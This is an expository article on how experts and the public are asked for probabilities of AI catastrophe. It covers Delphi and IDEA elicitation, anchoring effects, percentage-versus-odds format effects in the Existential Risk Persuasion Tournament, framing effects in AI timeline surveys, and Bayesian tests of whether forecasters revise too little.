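# Anchoring and sequential revision in expert elicitation of AI risk probabilities

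## How AI risk probabilities are collected and revised

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting people to state their uncertainty as numbers. Engineers and ecologists use it when they need a probability but have too little data to calculate one. Researchers who study AI use it to estimate how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm, from costly cyberattacks to human extinction. Many of these exercises run in rounds, in which a person gives a figure, sees other figures, and can then revise. The other figures can be informative, but people can also shift their answers toward them more than that information justifies, which psychologists call anchoring.

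### Why the estimates come from people

Forecasters can estimate some risks from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the example of a large asteroid hitting Earth, for which there is a record of impacts over millions of years. AI catastrophes have no base rate. Data are thin even for smaller harms. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, found little data on realised harm directly linked to AI use. They make an exception for biological weapons, where recent years without attacks put an upper limit on the risk. More incidents would help people estimate hacking losses, but would help much less with extinction because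 it can't happen more than once.

AI developers face the same problem when they write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that judging how far to trust such an argument sometimes means assigning probabilities to future events. Outsiders then have trouble relying on the result because they can't reproduce a figure based on private judgment.

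Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, sorted the inputs to policy decisions by how much evidence supported them, with knowledge at one end, speculation at the other, and a broad area of "opinion" in between. An estimate of next year's losses from AI-assisted hacking is probably opinion, while an estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is closer to speculation. Dalkey found it hard to say how useful refined speculation would be to decision-makers.

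Organisers mostly put questions about AI risk to specialists in AI or in a particular kind of harm. Some also recruit superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were highly accurate. Karger's collaborator Philip Tetlock identified them by scoring their answers over a year or two on questions such as who would win a foreign election or where the price of gold would go. Their record therefore covers short-run questions. Karger adds that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. A one-in-a-thousand chance of something happening by 2100 is far outside that range.

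### One question through two rounds

A question about AI risk has to specify the event and the date, since people use "AI risk" for anything from an annoyance to extinction. An organiser might ask, for example, for the probability that AI will kill at least a tenth of the world's population within some five-year period before 2100. Karger's team wrote about three pages on what would count as an AI-caused existential catastrophe for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise held in 2022.

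In an invented example, five panel members work alone in the first round and send in private estimates of 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The organiser then returns feedback, which could be the median (5%), the full spread of answers, the reasons people gave, or some mix of these. The member at 40% reads the reasons, realises she had been counting wars in which AI played only a minor part, and lowers her estimate to 15%. The member at 0.5% finds an argument he hadn't considered and raises his to 1%. The other three keep their original estimates.

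Last, the organiser computes an aggregate, a single figure that stands for the panel. The median is 5% in both rounds, but the mean falls from 11.5% to 6.6% because one person had misread the question. An aggregate can therefore change a good deal without anybody thinking differently about AI, or stay the same while individuals revise, so it is necessary to look at the individual answers to see how a second round affected people's judgment.

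### The Delphi method

This way of working goes back to the Delphi method, which staff at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the early 1950s. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Seven experts answered five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals, according to *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968). One of their tasks was to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount.

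Dalkey lists three features that define the method. Panel members answer anonymously, they answer more than once with controlled feedback between rounds, and the group's opinion is a statistic computed from the last round's answers, so nobody has to negotiate a joint statement. He wanted to avoid the problems of face-to-face discussion, where the person who talks most has the most influence even though talkativeness has little to do with knowledge, much of the conversation serves personal or group interests, and people feel pressure to conform.

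Brown follows a single question, the world's population in the year 2000, through four questionnaires:

1. Each expert gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4.
2. The experts see the median and the interquartile range, which is the span of the middle half of the answers. They reconsider their estimates and give reasons.
3. They see the updated median and range with a summary of the reasons for high and low figures, and they criticise the reasons that fail to convince them.
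4. They see the updated figures and the counter-arguments, then give a final estimate. The median of these final estimates becomes the group's answer.

In this sequence, experts see the panel's numbers before the reasons for them, so when they answer the second questionnaire they know the middle of the group's estimates but not why it lies there.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider it. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an outlier knows something the others don't. But it makes extra work only for people far from the median, which gives a busy expert a reason to move toward the median that has nothing to do with the question.

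### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi protocol in which experts give private estimates before and after a discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues wrote the detailed manual for conservation scientists, *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, and Murray and colleagues have since adapted the protocol to AI risk.

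The manual recommends about ten to twenty participants. While they investigate, they may consult any source and anyone outside the panel, but they must not discuss the questions with each other. To estimate a probability, each person states the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and then a best guess. The manual uses this order to keep people from fixing on a best guess and building a range around it.

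Questions about quantities have a fourth step, in which the person says how confident they are that the truth lies inside the range. An analyst then rescales every range to a common confidence level so that the panel can compare them. With *B* for the best guess, *L* for the lowest value, *C* for the stated confidence and *S* for the common level, the new lower bound is *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*, and the upper bound's distance from *B* is scaled by the same factor. Someone who expects 50 attacks a year, with a range of 20 to 100 and 60% confidence, gets a range of 10 to about 117 at the 80% level. Because participants didn't choose the rescaled bounds themselves, Hemming and colleagues tell them to correct the range in the second round if it doesn't match what they believe.

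As feedback, participants see a graph of everyone's estimates under codenames, along with the group average. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, test people's reasoning and share evidence. It isn't meant to produce agreement, whereas Dalkey and Helmer described the aim of their early Delphi work as the most reliable consensus of expert opinion. Each participant then makes a second estimate, again in private. The organisers leave out anyone who quit after the first round, and average the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately.

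### Repeated surveys

A repeated panel survey can resemble a slow Delphi process, because people answer the same questions again and their answers change. Karger's example is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose organisers have regularly asked forecasters about inflation, economic growth and unemployment since the 1960s. He would like to see beliefs about existential risk tracked over time in a similar way.

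Such a survey needs no feedback or discussion, and respondents may never see each other's answers. The time between surveys matters even more. Hemming and colleagues allow two to six weeks for a whole IDEA exercise, so the world usually changes little between rounds, and most revision comes from feedback or second thoughts. Between two surveys a year apart, a new AI system may have come out or a government may have passed a law, so a changed answer may be a reaction to the news. An unchanged answer is also harder to interpret, because the respondent has had a year of reasons to change it and has either judged that they cancel out or not thought about them.

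### Where an earlier figure comes from

An anchor is any number a person encounters before making an estimate, whether or not it is informative. In AI elicitation, anchors usually come from the organisers, the respondent's own previous answer or other people, and respondents have a different reason to pay attention to each.

Organisers supply figures when they add background material or examples to a question. Murray and colleagues give their experts base rates, incident reports and similar historical cases before asking for estimates. A good base rate deserves weight, but Hemming and colleagues warn that experts may anchor on background numbers, even irrelevant ones. They advise withholding such material until the discussion after the first round, so that experts start from their own reasoning and sources. Experts who haven't seen the base rate may miss something important, but if they all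 read the same figure first, they can't offer independent evidence about whether it applies.

A respondent's own previous answer is different, because it gives them no new information. It does reflect earlier thinking, possibly hours of it, so a respondent with no new evidence has good reason to repeat it. Insufficient adjustment occurs when new evidence arrives and the respondent revises the answer in the right direction but not far enough.

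Social influence is any change in a respondent's estimate that comes from learning what others estimate or think, whether or not the change is wise. Moving toward other people's answers is reasonable when they reflect facts or arguments that the respondent lacks. How far to move depends on things that are hard to see from a summary statistic, such as whether the answers were reached independently. For example, ten experts who all read the same influential essay don't provide ten separate pieces of evidence.

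In the second round of a Delphi survey, an expert may see the background material, her own first answer and the group's median at the same time. If she then changes her estimate only slightly, researchers can't tell from the revision alone whether she anchored on her first answer or found the median unconvincing.

### Odds and log-odds

To judge whether somebody revised an estimate "enough", researchers need a scale for measuring the change, and percentage points work badly for rare events. An alternative is to use odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio (the natural logarithm in the table).

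| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |

The step from 1% to 5% covers four percentage points, and the step from 5% to 20% covers fifteen. In log-odds they are nearly the same size, 1.65 and 1.56.

The log-odds scale suits revision because equally strong evidence moves every starting point by the same distance. In probability theory, evidence multiplies a person's odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't, and logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Suppose a warning sign is ten times as likely in a world headed for an AI catastrophe as in a world that isn't. Someone who began at 0.1% should end up at about 1%, and someone who began at 5% should end up at about 35%. The second revision looks much larger in percentage points, but both people have responded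 fully to the same evidence.

Percentage points still matter for other purposes, such as estimating expected deaths, where a rise of 30 points is more than thirty times as serious as a rise of 0.9. Karger compares forecasts both as ratios and as gaps in percentage points, and which of two differences is larger can depend on the measure.

### No outcome to score against

In an example from Barrett and colleagues, if one in every twenty days that a weather forecaster called sunny turned out otherwise, a listener can be 95% confident in the forecaster's next prediction of sun. Nobody can compile a record like that for human extinction. If it happened, no one would be left to check the forecasts, and if people are still alive in 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 1% chance and one who gave it 20% can both claim to have been reasonable.

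That makes revisions very hard to judge. A panel member who goes from 2% to 8% after seeing a median of 10% may have learned that the others knew something she didn't, or she may have disliked being the odd one out. Another who answers 1% in every round may have weighed each argument and found it weak, or he may have skimmed the feedback and typed his old number again. Agreement across the whole panel doesn't settle whether the revisions were sound either, since, as Dalkey points out, a group holds at least as much misinformation as any one of its members.

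Hemming and colleagues accept that experts' accuracy is usually impossible to check in the situations where people most need their judgment, so they suggest testing experts on carefully designed questions. Their worked example asks for the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef, which someone can count. For AI risk, most available test questions are about the near term, and skill at those may or may not carry over to estimating the small probability of an event many decades away. Karger said in 2024 that researchers did not know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that his team's figures could be too high or too low.

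Researchers can detect some errors in probability estimates without knowing the outcome. For example, a person who thinks extinction by 2050 is more likely than extinction by 2100 has made an error. Researchers can also test for anchoring by splitting people at random into two groups, showing each group a different arbitrary number, and asking both the same question. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the numbers influenced them.

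## How a number shown beforehand shifts the first estimate

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment on this effect in 1974. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a supposedly random number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. Clausen and Welsh (2018) report in *Multiple anchors and the MOLE* that the median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the number 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65, even though a random number carries no information about the United Nations.

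### Measuring the pull

To measure anchoring, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' median answers by the difference between the anchors. This ratio is the anchoring index, and for Tversky and Kahneman's experiment it is

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36.

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the medians ended up as far apart as the anchors. The index measures bias only if the anchors are arbitrary. If 10 and 65 had come from two almanacs, some of the shift in estimates toward them would have been reasonable.

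For small probabilities, the index works better in log-odds. In an invented example, one group sees an anchor of 0.001% and gives a median of 0.1%, while another sees 10% and gives a median of 1%. In percentage points the index is 0.9/9.999, or 0.09, which suggests the anchors had little effect. But the second group's median is ten times the first's, and in log-odds the index is 0.25. The scale matters much less for mid-range probabilities such as Tversky and Kahneman's, which give an index of about 0.32 in log-odds.

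### When a number deserves some weight

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger used a small example to show how someone can learn from a number. He asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to guess the chance that somebody in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning is around 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that lightning rarely kills people nowadays and that allergic reactions to stings are probably more common, and she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger thought the right answer was around 1 in 50,000.

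Seeing the lightning figure changed her estimate by a factor of more than 14. This looks like learning, because lightning and stings are similar risks, she could explain why one should be more common than the other, and her answer improved.

If Karger had asked her about extinction by AI, she would have learned almost nothing about AI from the lightning figure. It might still have helped by reminding her how small a probability can be. Karger suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. A list of rare events could therefore teach people to use the scale, but it could also pull their answers toward the numbers on the list. Both effects would lower the estimates, so researchers can't tell from the size of the drop how much of it was an improvement. Karger expects examples from across the whole range to improve forecasts of rare events,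 but said in 2024 that he didn't know whether they would.

### Why an arbitrary number has any effect

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust from the anchor and stop at the first value that seems reasonable. Suppose an expert would accept anything from 2% to 15% as the probability of some AI accident. She would stop near 15% if the anchor were 40%, and near 2% if it were 0.1%. If this explanation is right, anchors should have the most effect on people who would accept the widest range of answers. The effect should also shrink when people have a reason to keep adjusting, such as a payment for accuracy.

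Mussweiler and Strack (1999), whose account Clausen and Welsh also describe, think the anchor works through memory. People consider whether it could be the true answer, which affects where they start searching their memory for relevant facts. Someone who has just considered 40% may think of careless companies and fragile power grids, while someone who has considered 0.1% may think of backup systems and earlier warnings that came to nothing. Extra effort might not help, because people would still be working from a one-sided set of facts. Panel organisers could look for this effect by comparing the written reasons of a high-anchor and a low-anchor group, which should differ.

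The anchor may also change how people use the response scale without changing their beliefs. Next to 1 in 300,000, a probability of 1 in 1,000 looks large, so a person who thinks extinction by AI is "very unlikely" picks a smaller number to express the same opinion. In that case, the effect should disappear when people don't answer in probabilities, for example when they rank AI against other dangers or say how much they would spend to prevent each.

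Or people may take the number as a hint, assuming that a researcher wouldn't have mentioned it for no reason. If so, the number should have more effect when it comes from a credible source and none once people are convinced that it is random. Tversky and Kahneman's result is evidence against this being the whole explanation, provided their participants believed that the numbers were random. The explanation is harder to dismiss in expert elicitation, where the figures in a briefing usually come from someone who has studied the question.

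Several of these processes could operate in the same person. Clausen and Welsh report support for both the adjustment and memory accounts, and think both may contribute.

### Forecasts and experts

Clausen and Welsh describe anchoring as robust and cite numerous studies that have found it. But unlike a risk estimate, a question about the United Nations has an answer that somebody could look up. In their own experiment, they asked 62 people to forecast how many points various teams would score in upcoming Australian Football League matches. Before each forecast, participants said whether the team would score more or less than a given number (20, 90, 160, 230 or 300). On five of the questions, they then gave a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate, much as experts do in the IDEA protocol.

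The best estimates rose with the anchors, a small to medium effect (correlation 0.27). People who were more susceptible to anchoring also made larger errors, as one would expect when the anchors contain no information about the match.

Participants who often played or watched football were less susceptible to anchoring, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.46. But each person's susceptibility score was noisy because it came from only five answers, and watching a lot of football does not amount to professional expertise.

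Clausen and Welsh conclude that expertise may reduce anchoring but doesn't eliminate it. They cite Wilson and colleagues (1996), who found weaker anchoring in people who knew more, and Chapman and Johnson (1994), who found it weaker in people who were more certain of their answers. Northcraft and Neale (1987) and Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) still found anchoring in subject-matter experts.

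Even this partial protection may not carry over to AI risk. Anyone who watches football every week learns what a normal score looks like, but a machine-learning researcher can know a great deal about AI systems and have no more practice than anyone else at telling a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-a-million chance.

### The tournament's surveys of the public

The most striking case in AI risk elicitation involves members of the public. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from specialists and superforecasters. For comparison, the organisers recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and asked them about the same risks.

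The graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* also found a median of 5%, for extinction within 100 years, among 395 Americans recruited on another online platform.

The organisers then questioned people from the same sample again, in a different format. They first showed them ten probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then asked each person to estimate the chance of the event by filling in X in "1-in-X". The median estimates were far lower than before.

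| Event by 2100 | Original survey | "1-in-X" with ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The figure for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and the figure for extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. To justify a change that large, people would need about six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely in a world that avoids extinction as in one that doesn't. The examples provided no such evidence, because lightning deaths and presidential births have no bearing on whether humanity survives the century.

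The estimates fell sharply in the follow-up, but the AI median remained a similar share of the median for all causes, at 40% in the original survey and 50% in the follow-up. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if people had kept their opinions and changed the numbers they used to express them. It could also arise if most people picked a number close to the rarest examples on the list.

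### Percentages, odds and examples

The follow-up differed from the original survey in its response format and in whether it gave examples, and its respondents had already answered the questions once. No group experienced only one of these changes, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which introduced the tournament's results, one critic pointed out that people mostly see percentages used for moderately likely events, such as a party winning an election, and odds for very unlikely ones, such as winning the lottery. The response format might therefore lead somebody who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely to write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in a million when asked for odds.

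Karger gives an example of someone who considered the risk low but still named a high percentage. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean toward a lower risk, and then put it at perhaps 15%.

Research on how people read probabilities is consistent with this. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "5%" less risky than "1 in 20". If so, someone trying to convey the same low level of concern would have to choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. Percentages below 1% also need decimals, and it would be easy to lose count of the zeros in the follow-up's median for AI, which would be about 0.0000033%. However, none of this research asked people to produce the numbers,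 and a difference in how risky 5% sounds does not show that the format could change estimates by a factor of 600,000.

The tournament's data also contain some evidence that the percentage format does not explain everything. When the public estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030, instead of by 2100, the median was 0.001%. At least half of these people could evidently give a very small percentage when they thought it was right.

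Most of the evidence that the examples lowered the estimates comes from another follow-up that Karger described to Rodriguez. The organisers removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", so a different list would have produced a different probability from the same opinion. Karger was unsure whether they were badly miscalibrated or just trying to say that the risk was very low. He didn't give the new median, so the follow-up shows that the examples affected some people, but not how much of the original drop they caused.

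That result is also a reason not to treat 1 in 30 million as the public's real estimate. If some respondents chose the lowest example on the list, that figure depends on the organisers' choice of examples at least as much as the original 2% depends on the percentage format.

### Whether the experts were anchored too

The tournament's specialists and superforecasters also gave their probabilities as percentages, and they received background material that included earlier forecasts. A critic noted that four of the seven forecasts listed for AI risk were 5%; the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 began at 6% and finished at 3%, and the critic doubted that its closeness to 5% was a coincidence. He thought the experts were reluctant to stray far from the listed figures, while superforecasters were better at resisting them and at noticing that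 they came mostly from one intellectual community.

That community is effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long taken extinction risks seriously. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may have agreed with the earlier forecasts because they resembled the people who made them and had read the same arguments, in which case they might have answered around 5% without any list. One participant thought this likely. He also recalled, though not with certainty, that about an eighth of his group had borrowed the structure of a well-known estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps, and put in their own numbers. Those people were relying on Carlsmith's argument, good or bad, rather than drifting toward a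 bare number.

The superforecasters saw the same material as the experts, but their first estimates had a median of 0.5%, about a twelfth of the experts' figure. The list can't explain that gap if it pulled everyone equally. Anchoring could explain it only if experts were more susceptible than superforecasters, which is plausible, but nobody measured susceptibility in either group.

Even if the list did affect the experts, some of the effect may have been reasonable, because earlier surveys of AI researchers are evidence of a sort. But seven forecasts that came mostly from one community deserve less weight than seven independent ones.

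An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking in a personal capacity, replied to the related criticism about percentages and odds. The employee said the team had thought about various framing effects when it designed the tournament but hadn't spent much time on this one, and the size of the effect in the public survey surprised them. The employee still thought that it had probably affected the tournament's own participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views, which the question's format was less likely to sway, and superforecasters were more fluent in probability than the average graduate.

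The critic accepted the direction of this argument but didn't think it was enough. The public's answers moved by almost six orders of magnitude, so a much weaker effect could still be very large. He imagined a drop of four orders of magnitude for experts and three for superforecasters, which would take the experts' 3% to about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' final median of 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. He also wondered whether the experts' considered views had themselves begun as an effect of the format, since someone who first thought about extinction in percentages may have repeated the resulting figure until it became settled.

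The spread of individual answers supports the employee's point about superforecasters. Leaving out those who answered exactly zero, the highest estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 among the 88 superforecasters was 100 billion times the lowest, so some of them were plainly comfortable with extremely small percentages. Nearly all of the 29 AI experts answered between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. But their answers for extinction by 2030 spread over around ten orders of magnitude, so many of them could give tiny percentages too. A change of format therefore seems unlikely to lower the experts' estimates by anything like as much as the public's. Whether it would lower them by a factor of two or a hundred is an open question, and a factor of a hundred would change most conclusions that people draw from the 3%.

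### An experiment that would settle it

Karger said in September 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't yet tried the odds format with examples on experts or superforecasters. A useful experiment would vary the answer format and the examples separately and assign both at random. Half the participants would answer in percentages and half in odds. Within each half, some would see no examples, some only fairly common events, and some a list that runs down to 1 in 10 million. Commenters on the institute's announcement suggested much the same thing. One proposed showing the rare events as percentages, with death by lightning at 0.0003%, and comparing this with an odds version whose examples went no lower than the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

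If the estimates collapse in both formats whenever the list includes rare examples, the examples are responsible. If they collapse in the odds format even when the list stops at car accidents, the format is responsible. It is also possible that each has little effect without the other.

To test the effect of the background material, the organisers could show half the participants the earlier AI forecasts before their first estimate, and show the rest only afterwards. They should also ask everyone to rank extinction by AI against a few other events. If the probabilities change with the format while the rankings stay the same, people are using the response scale differently but still hold the same beliefs about AI.

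With 29 AI experts, such a study would compare formats using groups of about 15 people. That is probably enough to detect a hundredfold change but not a doubling. Any effect of the list of earlier forecasts is likely to be nearer a doubling, which would take hundreds of respondents to detect.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Surveys of that size exist, and one series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI from the research group AI Impacts, already assigns AI researchers at random to different versions of a question. It deals mainly with when AI will reach certain milestones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 edition. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within a set number of years, such as 20 (the fixed-years framing). The other half gave the number of years until the milestone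 reached a set probability, such as 50% (the fixed-probabilities framing).

Both versions measure the same belief, a probability curve that rises from 0% toward 100% over time. In the fixed-years framing, respondents estimate the probability by certain dates, while in the fixed-probabilities framing they estimate the dates at which the curve reaches certain probabilities. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first edition of the survey, treats the two framings as logically equivalent apart from the points they sample on the curve. Respondents nevertheless answered them differently on every prediction question, as they had in pilot studies.

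The 2023 medians for high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, were as follows.

| Framing | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 50 |
| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
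| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

The median forecast reaches 50% after 20 years in the fixed-probabilities framing and after 40 in the fixed-years framing. At 20 years, the medians are 50% and 30%, so the odds differ by a factor of about 2.3. This difference is tiny compared with the one in the public's answers in the tournament follow-up, but respondents were randomly assigned to a framing, so the framing caused it, and they were AI researchers answering questions about their own field.

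The gap also appears in forecasts about a single occupation. Adamczewski found that the median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities framing, about 85% of respondents put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

This effect is related to anchoring but isn't a clean example of it. A standard anchoring experiment varies one number and keeps the question the same, whereas here the two groups supply different quantities. Several of the same processes could still be involved. Respondents who must name the year in which a milestone becomes 90% likely have to imagine that it will eventually happen, and may think of reasons why it would. Those asked for the chance within ten years can simply answer 0%, which was the median answer for the full automation of labour, meaning machines that can do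 any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

Wording can matter even more than the choice between years and probabilities. Adamczewski applied the earlier analysts' method, which combines both framings, to the 2023 answers. The estimated chance that machines could do every task reached 50% in 2047, while the chance that they could do every occupation reached 50% only in 2110. These answers are hard to reconcile because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

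The 2017 analysis dealt with the framing effect by averaging the two versions into a single curve. This is the right correction only if the framings err by similar amounts in opposite directions. The averaged forecast is too early if the fixed-years answers are closer to what researchers would say after thinking it over, and too late if the fixed-probabilities answers are closer.

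## When people revise their own earlier estimate too little

After the first round, respondents can anchor on their own earlier answers. But to show that someone adjusted too little, researchers need a standard for how much that person should have adjusted.

### How far the evidence should move someone

The usual standard is Bayesian revision, in which evidence multiplies a person's odds. Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance that an AI system will cause a major blackout by 2035. She then learns of a near miss, and judges that such a near miss is four times as likely if the blackout is coming as if it isn't. Her odds should rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17.4%.

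Suppose she stops at 8%. She has covered 3 of the 12.4 percentage points, about a quarter, or 0.50 of 1.39 in log-odds, about 36%. Her answer would be correct if the near miss were only 1.65 times as likely when a blackout is coming as when one is not.

She could have arrived at 8% by two different mistakes. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use a formula that separates them:

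new odds = (old odds)^α × (evidence ratio)^β

For a Bayesian, α and β are both 1. Someone with β below 1 gives too little weight to the evidence, and someone with α above 1 gives too much weight to what they already believed. The expert's 8% fits a β of 0.36 and an α of 1.3 equally well. The two values would lead to different estimates if the expert had seen no evidence, or evidence that pointed the other way.

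| Starting from 5% | Evidence for, ratio 4 | No evidence | Evidence against, ratio 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 17.4% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Discounts evidence (β = 0.36) | 8% | 5% | 3.1% |
| Overweights prior belief (α = 1.3) | 8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The person who discounts evidence stays too close to 5% whichever way the evidence points, as we would expect from an anchor. The other person drifts toward certainty that there will be no blackout, even without news. Augenblick and Rabin regard this as a form of confirmation bias. An organiser can't tell from a single upward revision which of the two people is on the panel.

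### Good reasons to stay put

In a real panel, nobody knows the likelihood ratio, and it is often close to one. For example, a chatbot that threatens a user makes headlines, but if this would happen about as often whether or not AI stays under control, the news should hardly change anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

Experts may also have good reason to revise little on strong evidence if they already expected it. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that some AI system will pass a hard hacking test this year. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 6% if one passes and 2% if none does, so her estimate today is 5.6%. If a system passes, she should go up to 6%, a change that disappears if she rounds to whole numbers. If the year ends without a pass, she should drop to 2%. A colleague who had thought a pass unlikely should revise much more when a system passes, but that wouldn't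 make him more open-minded.

The evidence may also be unrelated to why a person is worried. Someone whose whole estimate comes from engineered pathogens can ignore a breakthrough in robotics. The same explanations may apply to the adversarial collaboration described later, in which forecasters argued at length and barely changed their figures.

Organisers could rule out some other explanations for an unchanged estimate by asking people in advance what they expect to see and what they would conclude from it. If someone said in January that she would raise her estimate from 2% to 6% if an AI system passed a test, and she still answers 2% after it passes, her unchanged estimate needs an explanation.

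### When the same number means a different belief

When a question has a fixed deadline, repeating an earlier estimate as the deadline approaches can imply a higher risk per year. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI accident will happen within five years, with the same risk in each year. The chance of no accident in five years is 0.9, so the chance of none in four years is 0.9^(4/5), or about 0.919. The estimate should therefore fall to about 8.1% after one year without an accident, 6.1% after two and 4.1% after three.

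A respondent who repeats an estimate of 10% after the first of five years is assigning the same total risk to the remaining four. This raises her implied yearly risk by a quarter. She may have learned something alarming, or she may have repeated her earlier number without accounting for the shorter period.

The size of the correction depends on when the accident could happen. If the systems that could cause it won't exist until the third year, a first year without an accident is almost no evidence about the risk, and the estimate can stay at 10%. No correction is needed if the question is always about "the next five years", because the deadline moves forward each time. Over long periods the correction is tiny. At constant risk, a 5% chance of extinction over 78 years falls to 4.94% after the first year.

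AI surveys often use short deadlines. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030 if AI progress is rapid. If the deadline is the end of 2030 and the risk is constant, a year without a catastrophe should lower that estimate to about 0.8%, but most people would probably still write 1%.

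### Patterns in a series of revisions

A forecaster who uses everything she knows shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next, because if she could, she should have revised already. Researchers can therefore check her revisions for predictable patterns without waiting for the outcome. If her estimate rises from 5% to 8%, then 11%, 14% and 17%, with no news after the first step, she seems to be catching up slowly with evidence she already had. If it jumps from 5% to 30%, falls to 10% and rises to 25%, she seems to be overreacting to each day's headlines.

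Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a formal test of whether forecasters revise too little. If forecasts are efficient, each revision is uncorrelated with earlier ones. He applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests the correlation was positive, so an upward revision tended to be followed by another. This is consistent with forecasters absorbing news too slowly.

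Slow absorption is only one kind of insufficient adjustment. The expert with a β of 0.36 might instead never catch up. She moves her estimate a bit over a third as far as each piece of evidence warrants and doesn't return to that evidence later, so her revisions are about as unpredictable as the news. Augenblick and Rabin point out that this kind of discounting would produce no correlation between successive revisions, apart from a mechanical effect of whether the estimate is above or below 50%.

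A panel's average estimate can also keep moving in one direction when no member revises too little, so such a run is weak evidence about any individual. Suppose three panel members all start at 5% and the same report should take each of them to 17.4%, but they read it in different months. The panel's mean rises from 5% to 9.1%, 13.3% and then 17.4%, even though each member revised fully on the day they read the report.

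### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin developed a second test, which compares how much a person's estimates move with how much more certain they become. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

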